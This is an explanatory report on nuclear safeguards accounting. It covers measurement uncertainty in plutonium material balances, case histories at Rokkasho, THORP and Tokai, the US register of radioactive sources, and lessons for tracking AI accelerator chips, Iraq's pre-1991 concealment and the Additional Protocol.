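The IAEA distinguishes two kinds of measurement error. Random error makes some measurements too high and others too low, so it partly cancels out over many measurements. Systematic error stays the same throughout a series of measurements. If a technician has calibrated a tank's level gauge wrongly, each reading is wrong in the same direction, and repeating the reading does not reduce the error.

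Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 200 tankfuls of 40 kg, and each measurement of a tankful has a random error of 1 percent, or 0.4 kg. The random error in a total grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so for the year it is 0.4 × √200, or 5.7 kg. If the input measurements also share a systematic error of 0.8 percent, that error applies to the whole 8,000 kg and amounts to 64 kg. A separate systematic error of 0.6 percent, shared by the measurements of the plutonium leaving the plant, would amount to 48 kg.

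Errors from independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the balance of beginning inventory (PB), increases (X), decreases (Y) and ending inventory (PE), this gives:

σMUF = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²)

If the plant is empty at the beginning and end of the year, the two inventory terms drop out, and σMUF is √(5.7² + 64² + 48²), or about 80 kg. Almost all of it comes from the systematic errors. Measuring each tankful four times instead of once would halve the random part but reduce σMUF by only about 150 grams. To reduce it substantially, the staff would need better calibration and reference materials, or different instruments.

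Real plants have many more sources of error, so the IAEA uses standard values that it derived in the 1970s from operating experience. The expected σMUF is 0.2 percent of the material in the balance for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for a separate waste store. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year therefore has an expected σMUF of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

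### The smallest loss the balance can reveal

Even when nothing is missing, MUF is zero only on average, so inspectors have to choose a threshold above which they raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of cases, the threshold is 1.645 σMUF, because a normally distributed error exceeds that value 5 percent of the time. In the example, the threshold is 132 kg.

A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to pull MUF down as to push it up. To trigger it with 95 percent probability, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 σMUF:

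detectable loss = 1.645 σMUF + 1.645 σMUF = 3.29 σMUF

For a σMUF of 80 kg, a loss must reach 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities, to be detected with 95 percent probability. With the same alarm threshold, a loss of 80 kg would trigger the alarm 26 percent of the time, and a loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity, about 6 percent of the time. The alarm would go off 5 percent of the time if nobody had taken anything, so the test is nearly worthless for detecting the loss of a single significant quantity. To detect 8 kg with 95 percent probability, the plant would need a σMUF of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of its throughput.

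The same formula gives the amount of material each type of plant can handle before the detectable loss exceeds one significant quantity. In the table, one significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

| Type of plant or store | Expected σMUF | Material in the balance at which the detectable loss reaches one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2 percent | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
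| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3 percent | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5 percent | 486 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8 percent | 2,850 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1 percent | 243 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap store | 4 percent | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25 percent | 10 kg of plutonium |

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar calculation in 1990 for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. He arrived at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Miller used the same 1 percent and the same factor of 3.29, so his result implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg. The round figure of 8,000 kg comes from assuming that plutonium makes up 1 percent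 of the 800 tonnes of spent fuel Rokkasho can process in a year. Japan's power companies expected about 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). At that throughput, the smallest detectable loss would be about 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities.

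The IAEA knew of the problem, and for a time it replaced the goal of detecting one significant quantity with a looser target, the accountancy verification goal, set at whatever loss a plant's measurements could reveal. According to Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of reprocessing, the term no longer appeared in the criteria the agency issued in 1991. Lyman says some people saw the removal as a tightening of standards, but suggests it could also have hidden how poorly the method performed.

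Lyman also argues that the accepted false-alarm rate is too low for an age of terrorism, and that the public would tolerate more alarms in return for better detection, as it does at airports. At a plant of this size, however, accepting a 20 percent false-alarm rate would give inspectors only a 23 percent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. Kuperman and colleagues also point out that operators may start to ignore frequent alarms or switch the system off.

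### Attempts to narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is more accurate measurement. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that the plant would fall far short of the detection goal even with an overall measurement uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 percent. At 8,000 kg a year, the detectable loss would still be 184 to 211 kg. The IAEA's standard uncertainty value for plutonium reprocessing was 1 percent when Miller wrote and was still 1 percent in the 2022 glossary.

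Closing the balance more often has a much larger effect, because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period.

| Balance for a plant handling 8,000 kg a year | Plutonium in the period | σMUF | Detectable loss | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, at 1 percent | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| Yearly, at 0.7 percent | 8,000 kg | 56 kg | 184 kg | 23 |
| Monthly, at 1 percent | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.7 |
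| Weekly, at 1 percent | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | 0.6 |

Miller proposed weekly balances for this reason, and in theory they would reveal the sudden removal of one significant quantity (8 kg). Testing 52 times a year would also produce more false alarms. If inspectors raised the weekly threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5 percent, the detectable loss would rise to about 7.3 kg, still below 8 kg.

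In practice, a large plant could not operate if it took a full physical inventory every week, because each one takes about a week, including the time staff need to clean out the equipment. Even with weekly inventories, a diverter could remove 8 kg over a year by taking 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly σMUF. To detect this, inspectors would have to add the weekly balances together. If the errors are independent from week to week, the sum has a σMUF of 1.54 × √52, or 11 kg, and the detectable loss is 36 kg. If the same calibration error persists all year, the sum has a σMUF of 80 kg, the same as the annual balance. The actual σMUF is somewhere between the two and depends on how often staff recalibrate their instruments and how independent the calibrations are.

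Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdowns. The operator keeps running records of all material and its measurement errors and shares them with inspectors. For equipment that staff cannot empty, the operator estimates the contents from instruments while the plant runs, and errors in these estimates limit the accuracy of the result. One such system at Rokkasho, the Plutonium Inventory and Management System, had a total uncertainty of 6 percent, according to Kuperman and colleagues. If the equipment it covers holds 50 kg of plutonium at the start and end of a week, each estimate has an error of 3 kg. If the two errors are independent, combining them with the 1.5 kg error from the week's flow gives a σMUF of 4.5 kg and a detectable loss of 15 kg. Any error common to both estimates cancels in the subtraction, which reduces σMUF. In this example, near-real-time accounting reduces the detectable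 loss from 33 significant quantities to about two, but only for an abrupt removal.

Cameras and seals do not change σMUF. Inspectors seal tanks of plutonium nitrate so that nobody can draw off solution unnoticed, and they install cameras where spent fuel enters the plant. A seal on a measured tank preserves continuity of knowledge and effectively turns the tank into an item. The process area has too many pipes, valves and pumps to seal or watch. A camera's contribution cannot be measured in kilograms, so its effect on the detection probability remains a matter of judgement. Johnson recommended supplementing the accounts with short-notice inspections at random times. Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that this had not yet happened.

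The IAEA does not rely on measurement alone, because someone who diverts plutonium still has to make it into a weapon. It relaxes its checks at declared plants in states where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear activities exist. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires the IAEA to be able to find every secret facility, and that a diverter could send the plutonium to another country. Their objection is sound as far as it goes, because weak verification of what a state declared is tolerable only if the agency is good at the harder job of finding what the state left out.

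### Rokkasho

Rokkasho was supposed to show how well these methods work together. Specialists from several countries spent about 15 years designing its safeguards alongside the plant, but some decisions favoured low cost and convenience. For example, the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with the operator, which Kuperman and colleagues consider an opportunity for tampering.

The plant has not yet entered regular operation. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began building it in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. Trials with spent fuel from 2006 to 2008 revealed technical problems, as Suzuki recounts in *Rokkasho redux* (2023). In August 2024 the company postponed completion for the 27th time, to the end of March 2027. It still had to satisfy Japan's nuclear regulator on several points, including the earthquake model used in the plant's design, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials'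 *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

Another delay looks likely. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, said in May 2026 that completion "will definitely be delayed", while the national government maintained that the deadline had not changed. A Japan Times article from September, available on nuclear-news as *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), gave no new date.

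The company published its latest operating plan in January 2026. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives 600 kg of plutonium for the six months from October 2027, rising to 3,200 kg a year from April 2030. With an uncertainty of 1 percent, the detectable loss would be about 20 kg in the first six months and 105 kg a year from 2030. A loss of two significant quantities could therefore go undetected in the material balance in the first six months, as could a loss of about 13 a year at half the plant's full capacity.

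### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England had near-real-time accounting when a pipe feeding one of its two accountancy tanks began to leak in 2004. By the time the operator, British Nuclear Fuels, found the leak, 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped into a sealed part of the plant. It contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg (nearly 24 significant quantities) of plutonium.

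Several safety instruments that should have detected the liquid were not working. The first warning came from the company's safeguards department, which noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. Staff confirmed the leak a month later, and the public learned of it on 9 May. Over the first eight months, the plant lost an average of about 24 kg of plutonium a month. Euratom, the European authority that inspected the plant, aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month. According to Lyman, its inspectors had access to the company's accounts and process data but did not raise an alarm before the company did.

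The leak's location partly explains the delay, because the solution escaped before staff could measure it in the tank. Staff could only notice that less plutonium was reaching the tank than the reactor operators had calculated, and such calculations are less accurate than a good tank measurement. Even a complete annual balance might have missed the loss. With the σMUF of 80 kg from the earlier example, a loss of 190 kg triggers the alarm in about 77 percent of cases.

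In 2001, staff from the company and Euratom described near-real-time accounting at THORP as "fully operational". After the leak, the company wrote that its accounting system was meant to provide overall balances, not to track material in real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. More charitably, the system may have existed but covered the plutonium only after it had entered the accounts. In February 2005, with the leak still undiscovered, an audit for Sellafield reported 29.6 kg of plutonium as material unaccounted for (MUF). The company correctly replied that such a figure did not mean that any material had left its plants, but the same reply would have sounded just as plausible for a much larger loss.

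### The shortfall at Tokai

Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, began operating in 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that, over the plant's lifetime, the plutonium it had measured was 206 kg less than the reactor operators had calculated for the fuel they sent there. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later, Japan revised the unexplained amount to 59 kg:

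| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Shortfall as first reported | 206 kg |
| Left in the hulls | −12 kg |
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | −106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | −29 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

All three explanations are physically reasonable. Plutonium remains in hulls and liquid waste, and one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. But the amounts are hard to determine precisely. Lyman points out that staff can measure plutonium in hulls and waste only roughly, and that calculating the decay requires knowing the original mix of isotopes in the fuel.

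Whether the remaining 59 kg is alarming depends on whether the measurement errors were constant or independent from year to year. If 206 kg was nearly 3 percent of the plutonium handled, the plant handled about 7,000 kg. A constant calibration error of 1 percent would amount to 70 kg, and 59 kg would be unremarkable. If the 1 percent errors were instead independent, σMUF over 25 years of equal throughput would be only 14 kg, and 59 kg would be more than four times as large. The published figures are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

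A separate plant at Tokai, which made plutonium fuel, resolved a similar shortage by recovering most of the missing plutonium. Soon after it opened in 1988, its staff noticed powder sticking inside the gloveboxes. They worked with specialists from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, to develop a way to measure the powder from outside, but the method had an uncertainty of about 15 percent. By 1994 MUF had reached 69 kg. Even if nearly all of that was in the gloveboxes, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, so the IAEA could not rule out a diversion and asked the operator to cut them open. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public that year. Cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that MUF was below 10 kg.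 Recovering the plutonium is much stronger evidence against diversion than revising an estimate of how much went into the waste.

### Diversion into MUF, and how to adjust the balance

The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for taking plutonium without falsifying the accounts and relying on σMUF to hide the loss. At a plant with a σMUF of 80 kg, a diverter who took 50 kg would set off the alarm only about 15 percent of the time.

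Alternatively, the diverter can remove the plutonium from a can or tank and leave the records unchanged. MUF then stays small, but the container's contents no longer match the declaration, and an inspector who measures them may notice. The IAEA calls this diversion into D, after the D statistic, which compares the operator's values with the inspectors'.

A diverter can take more without falsifying any container by overstating the measured discards. The IAEA calls such entries MUF tuners, and they also include transfers to waste, nuclear losses and corrections to earlier entries. Each one reduces the book inventory, and therefore MUF, by the amount the operator records, so the operator can bring MUF to any value if the entries aren't verified.

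Suppose measurement error alone would have produced a MUF of 20 kg in a given year, and the operator secretly removes 150 kg. MUF rises to 170 kg, above the alarm threshold of 132 kg. The operator then reports that an extra 145 kg went into the liquid waste, and MUF falls to 25 kg. Reporting an extra 170 kg would have brought MUF to zero, but several years of near-zero MUF would look suspicious. With a σMUF of 80 kg, MUF should come within 5 kg of zero only about one year in twenty. The IAEA therefore examines trends in MUF and in waste write-offs over several years as well as the latest balance.

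The IAEA distinguishes measured discards, which the operator has disposed of, from retained waste, which the operator considers unrecoverable for now but keeps on site. Retained waste leaves the inventory of the material balance area but stays under safeguards, so inspectors can go back to it. They have much less to check when an operator reports plutonium as discarded.

Japan's revision of the Tokai shortfall consisted almost entirely of such entries: 118 kg in waste and hulls, and 29 kg lost to radioactive decay, which the IAEA counts as a nuclear loss. Neither Lyman nor Kuperman and colleagues present evidence that anyone diverted plutonium at Tokai, and Kuperman and colleagues describe Japan's efforts to cooperate with the IAEA as apparently in good faith. The explanation may well be right, but a dishonest operator missing 147 kg could have submitted the same table as an honest one with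 poor waste measurements.

Inspectors guard against this by recalculating MUF from their own measurements. For any category they have not measured, however, they use the operator's value, so an unverified waste figure enters their balance unchanged. Measuring the waste only partly solves the problem. If inspectors had measured the 106 kg in Tokai's liquid waste with the 25 percent uncertainty that the IAEA expects for stored waste, the error would have been about 27 kg, and they could have detected an overstatement with 95 percent probability only if it exceeded 87 kg.

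## Sealed radioactive sources: a register of objects that are sold, lost and thrown away

Fuel assemblies and separated plutonium stay within a small number of guarded plants, but sealed radioactive sources are in hospitals and factories and on building sites. Each is radioactive material inside a strong metal capsule, and most are no larger than a fingernail, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Doctors use them to treat cancer, manufacturers to sterilise medical instruments, and inspectors to find flaws in welds. Their owners trade them, ship them by road, sometimes lose them, and eventually have to dispose of them. In these respects, no other item that nuclear regulators count is as similar to commercial AI chips.

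The United States keeps an item-by-item account of the more dangerous sources in the National Source Tracking System, a database that the NRC opened in December 2008. Regulators wanted tighter control after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because terrorists could use a source in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Congress made a tracking system mandatory in 2005.

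### Which sources the register covers

The IAEA sorts sources into five categories by how dangerous they are. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) defines the top three as multiples of the amount that can cause permanent injury. Category 3 runs from one to ten times that amount, category 2 from ten to 1,000 times, and category 1 is anything above 1,000 times. The register lists only individual sources in categories 1 and 2. Some isotopes are more harmful than others, so each has its own thresholds, measured in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays per second.

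| Isotope | Typical use | Half-life | Category 2 starts at | Category 1 starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | Sterilisation, cancer treatment | 5.3 years | 0.3 TBq | 30 TBq |
| Iridium-192 | Weld inspection | 74 days | 0.8 TBq | 80 TBq |
| Americium-241 with beryllium | Surveying oil wells | 432 years | 0.6 TBq | 60 TBq |
| Caesium-137 | Irradiating blood | 30 years | 1 TBq | 100 TBq |

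NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) counts about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities in the United States. An older NRC page gives the register's total as 76,000 sources, just over half of them in category 1 and most of them cobalt-60. The register excludes nuclear material in fuel assemblies and fuel rods, so it would not have covered the rods lost at Millstone.

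### Reports from manufacture to disposal

Anyone who holds a tracked source needs a licence from the NRC or from a state that has taken over licensing by agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires licensees to report the manufacture, transfer, receipt, disassembly or disposal of a tracked source by the end of the next business day. The manufacturer's report gives the model, serial number, isotope, strength and date. A disposal report gives the waste manifest number and identifies the container in which the source was buried or stored.

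Suppose a manufacturer finishes a 3.7 TBq iridium-192 source on Monday and ships it on Wednesday to a weld-inspection company, which receives it on Friday. The manufacturer must report the manufacture by the end of Tuesday. Before shipping, it must check with the regulator, or in an online licence database, that the company may hold the source. It must then report the shipment by the end of Thursday, naming the recipient and the expected arrival date. The company must report the receipt by the end of the following Monday. If it never does, the shipment stays open in the database, much like a mismatch between two states' reports to the IAEA.

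The source will leave the register after about 163 days, when it has decayed to 0.8 TBq, the threshold for iridium. The NRC tracks sources only until disposal, export or decay below the level of concern, so a source can leave the register without being moved.

Every January, each licensee must compare the sources it has with its entries in the register, file any missing reports, and confirm by 31 January that the data are correct. Licensees who discover an error at any other time have five business days to correct it.

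### Bringing in the sources already in use

When the register began, tens of thousands of sources were already in use. The NRC and the states knew who held licences and how much material each licence allowed, but had no record of the actual sources. In 2006 the NRC's inspector general found the data in the agency's interim database unreliable, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2006).

In November 2006, the regulators therefore issued a rule requiring each licensee to report its initial inventory, then every later transaction (NRC, 2006). The original deadlines were in November 2007, but NRC (2007) moved them to 31 January 2009. The rule also required manufacturers to give each new tracked source a unique serial number. For older sources without one, licensees could report other identifying information. The database identifies a source by manufacturer, model and serial number together, so two manufacturers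 can use the same serial number without causing confusion.

The starting inventory thus relied on what holders declared, and the only independent check on its completeness was the list of licences. Regulators could ask why a hospital with a licence for a large caesium source had reported none. But the list would not alert them if a company reported only four of its five sources, or if somebody held a source without a licence.

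Some omissions correct themselves. If the owner of an unlisted source sells it to an honest buyer, the buyer will report a receipt that matches no earlier entry. An iridium source that its owner left out in January 2009 would have decayed below the threshold within months. But a caesium-137 source of 2 TBq left out at the same time would stay above the threshold until 2039, and if its owner had forgotten it in a storeroom, no transaction would reveal it.

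The annual reconciliation may also miss a source that was never registered. According to NRC's *National Source Tracking System* (2016), the agency mails reconciliation packages to licensees that hold tracked sources at the end of December. If the agency takes their names from the register, a licensee whose only source was never registered will not receive a package. The licensee is still legally required to report the source, but would get no package to remind it.

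### Unmatched shipments

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) covers the register's first 16 months. In December 2009, 106 of 560 transfers (19 percent) were at least six months overdue, meaning the sender had reported a shipment but the register had no matching receipt. In April 2010, 242 of 1,276 (19 percent) were at least 30 days overdue. NRC staff told the auditors that nobody had reported a tracked source lost during the audit, so the likeliest explanation is faulty paperwork.

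The auditors found that most licensees had not obtained the smart cards they needed to enter data online, and many sent faxes instead. A contractor typed in about 70 percent of the transactions for December 2009, sometimes from illegible forms, and licensees got no confirmation that a fax had arrived. Some entries were duplicates, and others described shipments that had never taken place or sources too weak to need reporting. If the recipient's report arrived first, the recipient had to create a placeholder for the shipment. When the contractor later entered the sender's report, the database showed two shipments and one receipt.

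Clerical errors could hide a theft here, much as σMUF can in a bulk plant. If a thief had taken a source in transit in spring 2010, the theft would have added one more overdue shipment to the 242 already listed. Unlike a shortfall in a bulk material balance, each overdue entry identifies a source, a sender and a recipient, so staff can telephone both parties and settle the matter.

The audit is old, and the error rate it found is probably higher than today's. The NRC said in a 2026 statement on the reporting form that licensees file 73 percent of their reports online or by computer upload. About 977 licensees now report, making roughly 36,000 online transactions a year. Running the system costs the NRC about $3.4 million a year, or $43 per source, and reporting costs licensees another $700,000 or so. The NRC also built 97 optional fields into the database for the licensees' own benefit, such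 as a package number, but no licensee has ever used them. This suggests that a register should not rely on owners to volunteer information.

### Losses, thefts and the weekly check

Few of the most dangerous sources go missing in the United States. In its report to Congress for the 2025 fiscal year, NRC lists nine serious events, one of which was the loss of a source for industrial radiography, which is used to inspect welds. NRC officials told GAO of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990. In one case, a technician in Arizona stole three iridium-192 devices from his workplace in April 2019, intending to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. A theft like this generates no transaction, so the register would still list the employer as the holder until somebody noticed and reported the loss.

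Transport is another weak point. The IAEA's incident database contains 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material between 1993 and 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. Almost 55 percent, about 400, happened in transit, and in more than 59 percent of those cases the material is still missing. The figures cover many countries and many weaker sources, so they are a poor guide to the loss rate for sources on the American register. They do show why an overdue receipt matters, since a shipment is in transit between the sender's report and the recipient's.

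Between one January and the next, only the owner's security measures provide assurance that a source is still present. The rules have required holders of category 2 quantities to verify every week that the material is there, by looking, checking a tamper-indicating device or using it. In April 2026 the NRC proposed abolishing this check, arguing that staff handle many of these sources every day and would notice a loss anyway, and that licensees must still detect and respond to unauthorised removal. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance schedule (2025) gave 23 November 2026 as the date for the final rule.

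The argument works for a radiography device in daily use. It is weaker for a source that nobody has used for years, because the weekly check may be the only time anyone looks at it. Owners keep such sources partly because disposal is expensive. According to the Southeast Compact Commission, an American regional body for radioactive waste, GAO has pointed to practices that could encourage owners to dispose of sources sooner, such as possession fees or a deposit at purchase.

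### Just below the threshold

A buyer can stay off the register by buying several weaker sources. Two americium-beryllium sources of 0.4 TBq each fall into category 3, so neither is tracked, but together they contain 0.8 TBq and exceed the category 2 threshold of 0.6 TBq. Depending on their strength, two to ten category 3 sources make up a category 2 quantity.

In a 2022 investigation, GAO staff invented companies, forged a licence, and sent copies to vendors of category 3 sources. Two vendors accepted the forgery, took payment and shipped the sources, which the investigators refused on delivery. A third order failed because the forgery was spotted, according to the NRC. The NRC also confirmed that the register would not have detected the purchases, because the sources were below the register's threshold. Vendors could rely on a paper licence for category 3 sources but had to check with the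 regulator for category 1 and 2 sources.

The security rules do apply to any licensee with an aggregated category 1 or 2 quantity, according to the *Purpose* section of the Code of Federal Regulations' part on physical protection. But they rely on licensees to add up their own sources and comply. A buyer with a forged licence will do neither, and the regulator cannot calculate the total without a record of the smaller purchases.

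The problem was known before the register existed. In 2005, GAO's *Nuclear Security* reported that at nearly all the sites where the Department of Energy had recovered unwanted sources, the individual sources were too weak for the planned register, but together they were dangerous enough to justify collecting them.

In 2016, GAO recommended adding category 3 sources to the register. The NRC later drafted a narrower rule that would have required vendors to verify category 3 licences with the regulator, but the commissioners voted not to proceed. According to GAO, nearly all work on the recommendations had stopped by June 2024. GAO then asked Congress to require the tracking, but Congress had not acted by February 2025.

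The two agencies disagree about which harms the threshold should reflect. The NRC looks mainly at radiation injuries and says a category 3 source is unlikely to kill anyone. GAO also counts the cost of evacuating and cleaning up a city district, and estimates that a dirty bomb with a single category 3 quantity could cause billions of dollars of damage. If GAO is right about the cost, the threshold is too high even if nobody combines sources.

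### A register beside a material balance

The NRC also takes part in a national accounting system for nuclear material, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, which records quantities of plutonium and other materials but holds no data on individual items. The source register lists individual items and does not cover loose material. Twelve licensees report plutonium sources to the register, and the NRC cannot derive either set of records from the other.

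In safeguards terms, the register is a book inventory for the whole country, and each licensee's January check of its own sources is the physical inventory. NRC and state inspectors use the register when they visit, but no outside body verifies a random sample of all 80,000 sources each year, as IAEA inspectors do with the fuel in a pool. A licensee that confirms its list without looking at the sources could repeat the mistake made at Millstone and Vermont Yankee.

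Unlike a material balance, the register can show who last reported holding a particular object. But each entry depends on a licensed owner reporting it, and the first entry for an older source depends on what its owner declared in 2009.

### What would work for accelerators

Serial numbers would work for accelerators too, with the advantage that a die's electronic chip ID is harder to lose than the engraving on an old source. Reports from both parties to a sale would also work. The errors would probably resemble those of 2010, with late receipts and duplicate shipments, but each would concern an identifiable chip. At $43 per item, a register of a million accelerators would cost $43 million a year, which is little compared with the price of the accelerators, at tens of thousands of dollars each. The true figure could be lower, because much of the NRC's cost probably does not grow with the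 number of sources.

Disposal records would work less well for accelerators than for radioactive sources, because the owners' incentives differ. The owner of an old source has to pay to get rid of it and may be tempted to abandon it, whereas the owner of an accelerator can report it as scrapped and sell it. A disposal report for a chip would therefore need confirmation from a recycler who had read the serial number and destroyed the die.

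Aggregation matters more for chips than for sources, because a single category 1 source can kill, while concern about accelerators is almost always about thousands working together. To detect large clusters, a register would have to cover weaker chip models as well as the most powerful ones, since a buyer could assemble a cluster from the weaker ones. It would also have to record who controls each owner, since a buyer could evade a limit on each owner's total by splitting purchases among several companies.

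The source register has two advantages that a chip register would lack. First, a detector at a scrapyard gate or border post can pick up a source's gamma rays, unless heavy shielding blocks them, even if the source is unregistered. A switched-off accelerator in a crate looks like any other electronics. Second, every lawful holder of a tracked source has a licence, so regulators had a list of people to ask in 2009, and sellers can refuse unknown buyers. Companies generally need no licence to own accelerators, so a chip register would have to begin from some other list, such as the manufacturers' sales records.

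## Undeclared material and lost access: Iraq in 1991 and Iran since 2025

A register built from owners' reports can be accurate in every entry and still omit what matters most, as was true of Iraq's nuclear accounts before the 1991 Gulf War. Iran poses the opposite problem, because the IAEA knows roughly what should be there but inspectors cannot go and check.

### Tuwaitha before and after the war

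Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Most of the material it declared was at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with a Soviet-built research reactor and a smaller French one. The reactors' fuel contained about 41 kg of uranium-235, most of it in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors came about twice a year to count and check the fuel assemblies. On their last visit before the war, in November 1990, they found everything in order.

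Inspectors went only to the buildings at Tuwaitha where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and the site had dozens of others. In some of these, Iraqi scientists were enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that send a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve, so a separate collector catches them. By 1991 the scientists had made about 640 g of uranium enriched to roughly 7 percent. It contained only about 45 g of uranium-235, but Iraq was already installing calutrons at a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

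Iraq also misused a reactor that inspectors visited. Staff made a few fuel rods from undeclared natural uranium, irradiated them in the reactor, and separated a few grams of plutonium. The declared assemblies were all still present, so the count did not change.

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and gave the IAEA far wider access than a safeguards agreement does. Inspectors returned in May 1991. Bombs had wrecked the reactors, and Iraqi staff had moved part of the fuel to tanks sunk in the ground at a nearby site. The inspectors traced and verified the declared fuel, and by February 1994 the IAEA had sent the last of the highly enriched uranium abroad. Item accounting still worked after the bombing because the list of this fuel was complete, the assemblies were intact, and Iraq had to give inspectors access to them.

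Counting that fuel could not have revealed the calutrons. The evidence came from a defector, intelligence, and dust samples. In late June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July.

Iraq also planned to use its declared reactor fuel for a bomb. In 1995 it disclosed that it had started a crash programme in August 1990 to extract the fuel's highly enriched uranium. The air raids of January 1991 interrupted this work. The next inspection would have exposed the missing assemblies, but inspections were six months apart, so it might have come too late.

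### New powers for inspectors

The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, the reform that Hooper managed, named for its start in 1993 and its two-year deadline. The IAEA set out its proposals in two reports in 1995. Some were measures it could take under existing agreements, such as collecting environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. The others needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol.

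In addition to declaring its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must tell the IAEA what every building on a nuclear site is for, where it mines uranium, what relevant research it does without nuclear material, and where it manufactures items such as centrifuge parts. It must also report exports of specified nuclear equipment. Inspectors can ask for complementary access, a visit to check such information or resolve a question, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. At Tuwaitha, a rule of this kind would have let inspectors go from the reactor to the calutron buildings.

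The IAEA had also asked states for earlier notice of new plants. Under the old rule, a state normally had to submit a facility's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. The modified rule, known as Code 3.1, requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive agreement that does not apply it.

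Analysts apply the consistency checks that Hooper described to all this information, and evaluate the state as a whole instead of each facility separately. They work out the routes the state could take to obtain weapon material: diverting declared stocks, misusing a declared plant, building a secret one or importing the material. They then look for signs of each route and direct inspections towards the quickest and most plausible ones. For Iraq, this would have meant asking who was buying large magnets and vacuum equipment, and why.

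The result is a judgement without a detection probability. Inspectors cannot calculate one with the sampling formula because nobody knows how many secret buildings a state has. A hundred visits that find nothing make a hidden programme less likely, but how much less depends on how well the inspectors chose the sites.

### Why uranium leaves traces

Environmental sampling is the most powerful of the new tools and is simple to carry out. An inspector wipes a door frame, a ventilation duct or the top of a cabinet with a cotton cloth about 10 cm square, then seals the cloth in a bag. The IAEA sends the samples to its own laboratory near Vienna and to others in member states, labelled with codes so that the analysts do not know where they come from.

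The method works because plants that process uranium nearly always release some of it. Most modern enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when warmed. When staff connect or disconnect a cylinder, a little escapes and reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, which drift and settle. Calutrons are messier, because much of the uranium misses the collectors and coats the inside of the machine, and staff have to scrape and wash it off.

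Cleaning seldom removes all of it because a small amount of uranium can form so many particles. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium, so one gram of uranium could form about 200 billion of them. If a cleaning crew removed all but one in a billion, 200 would remain.

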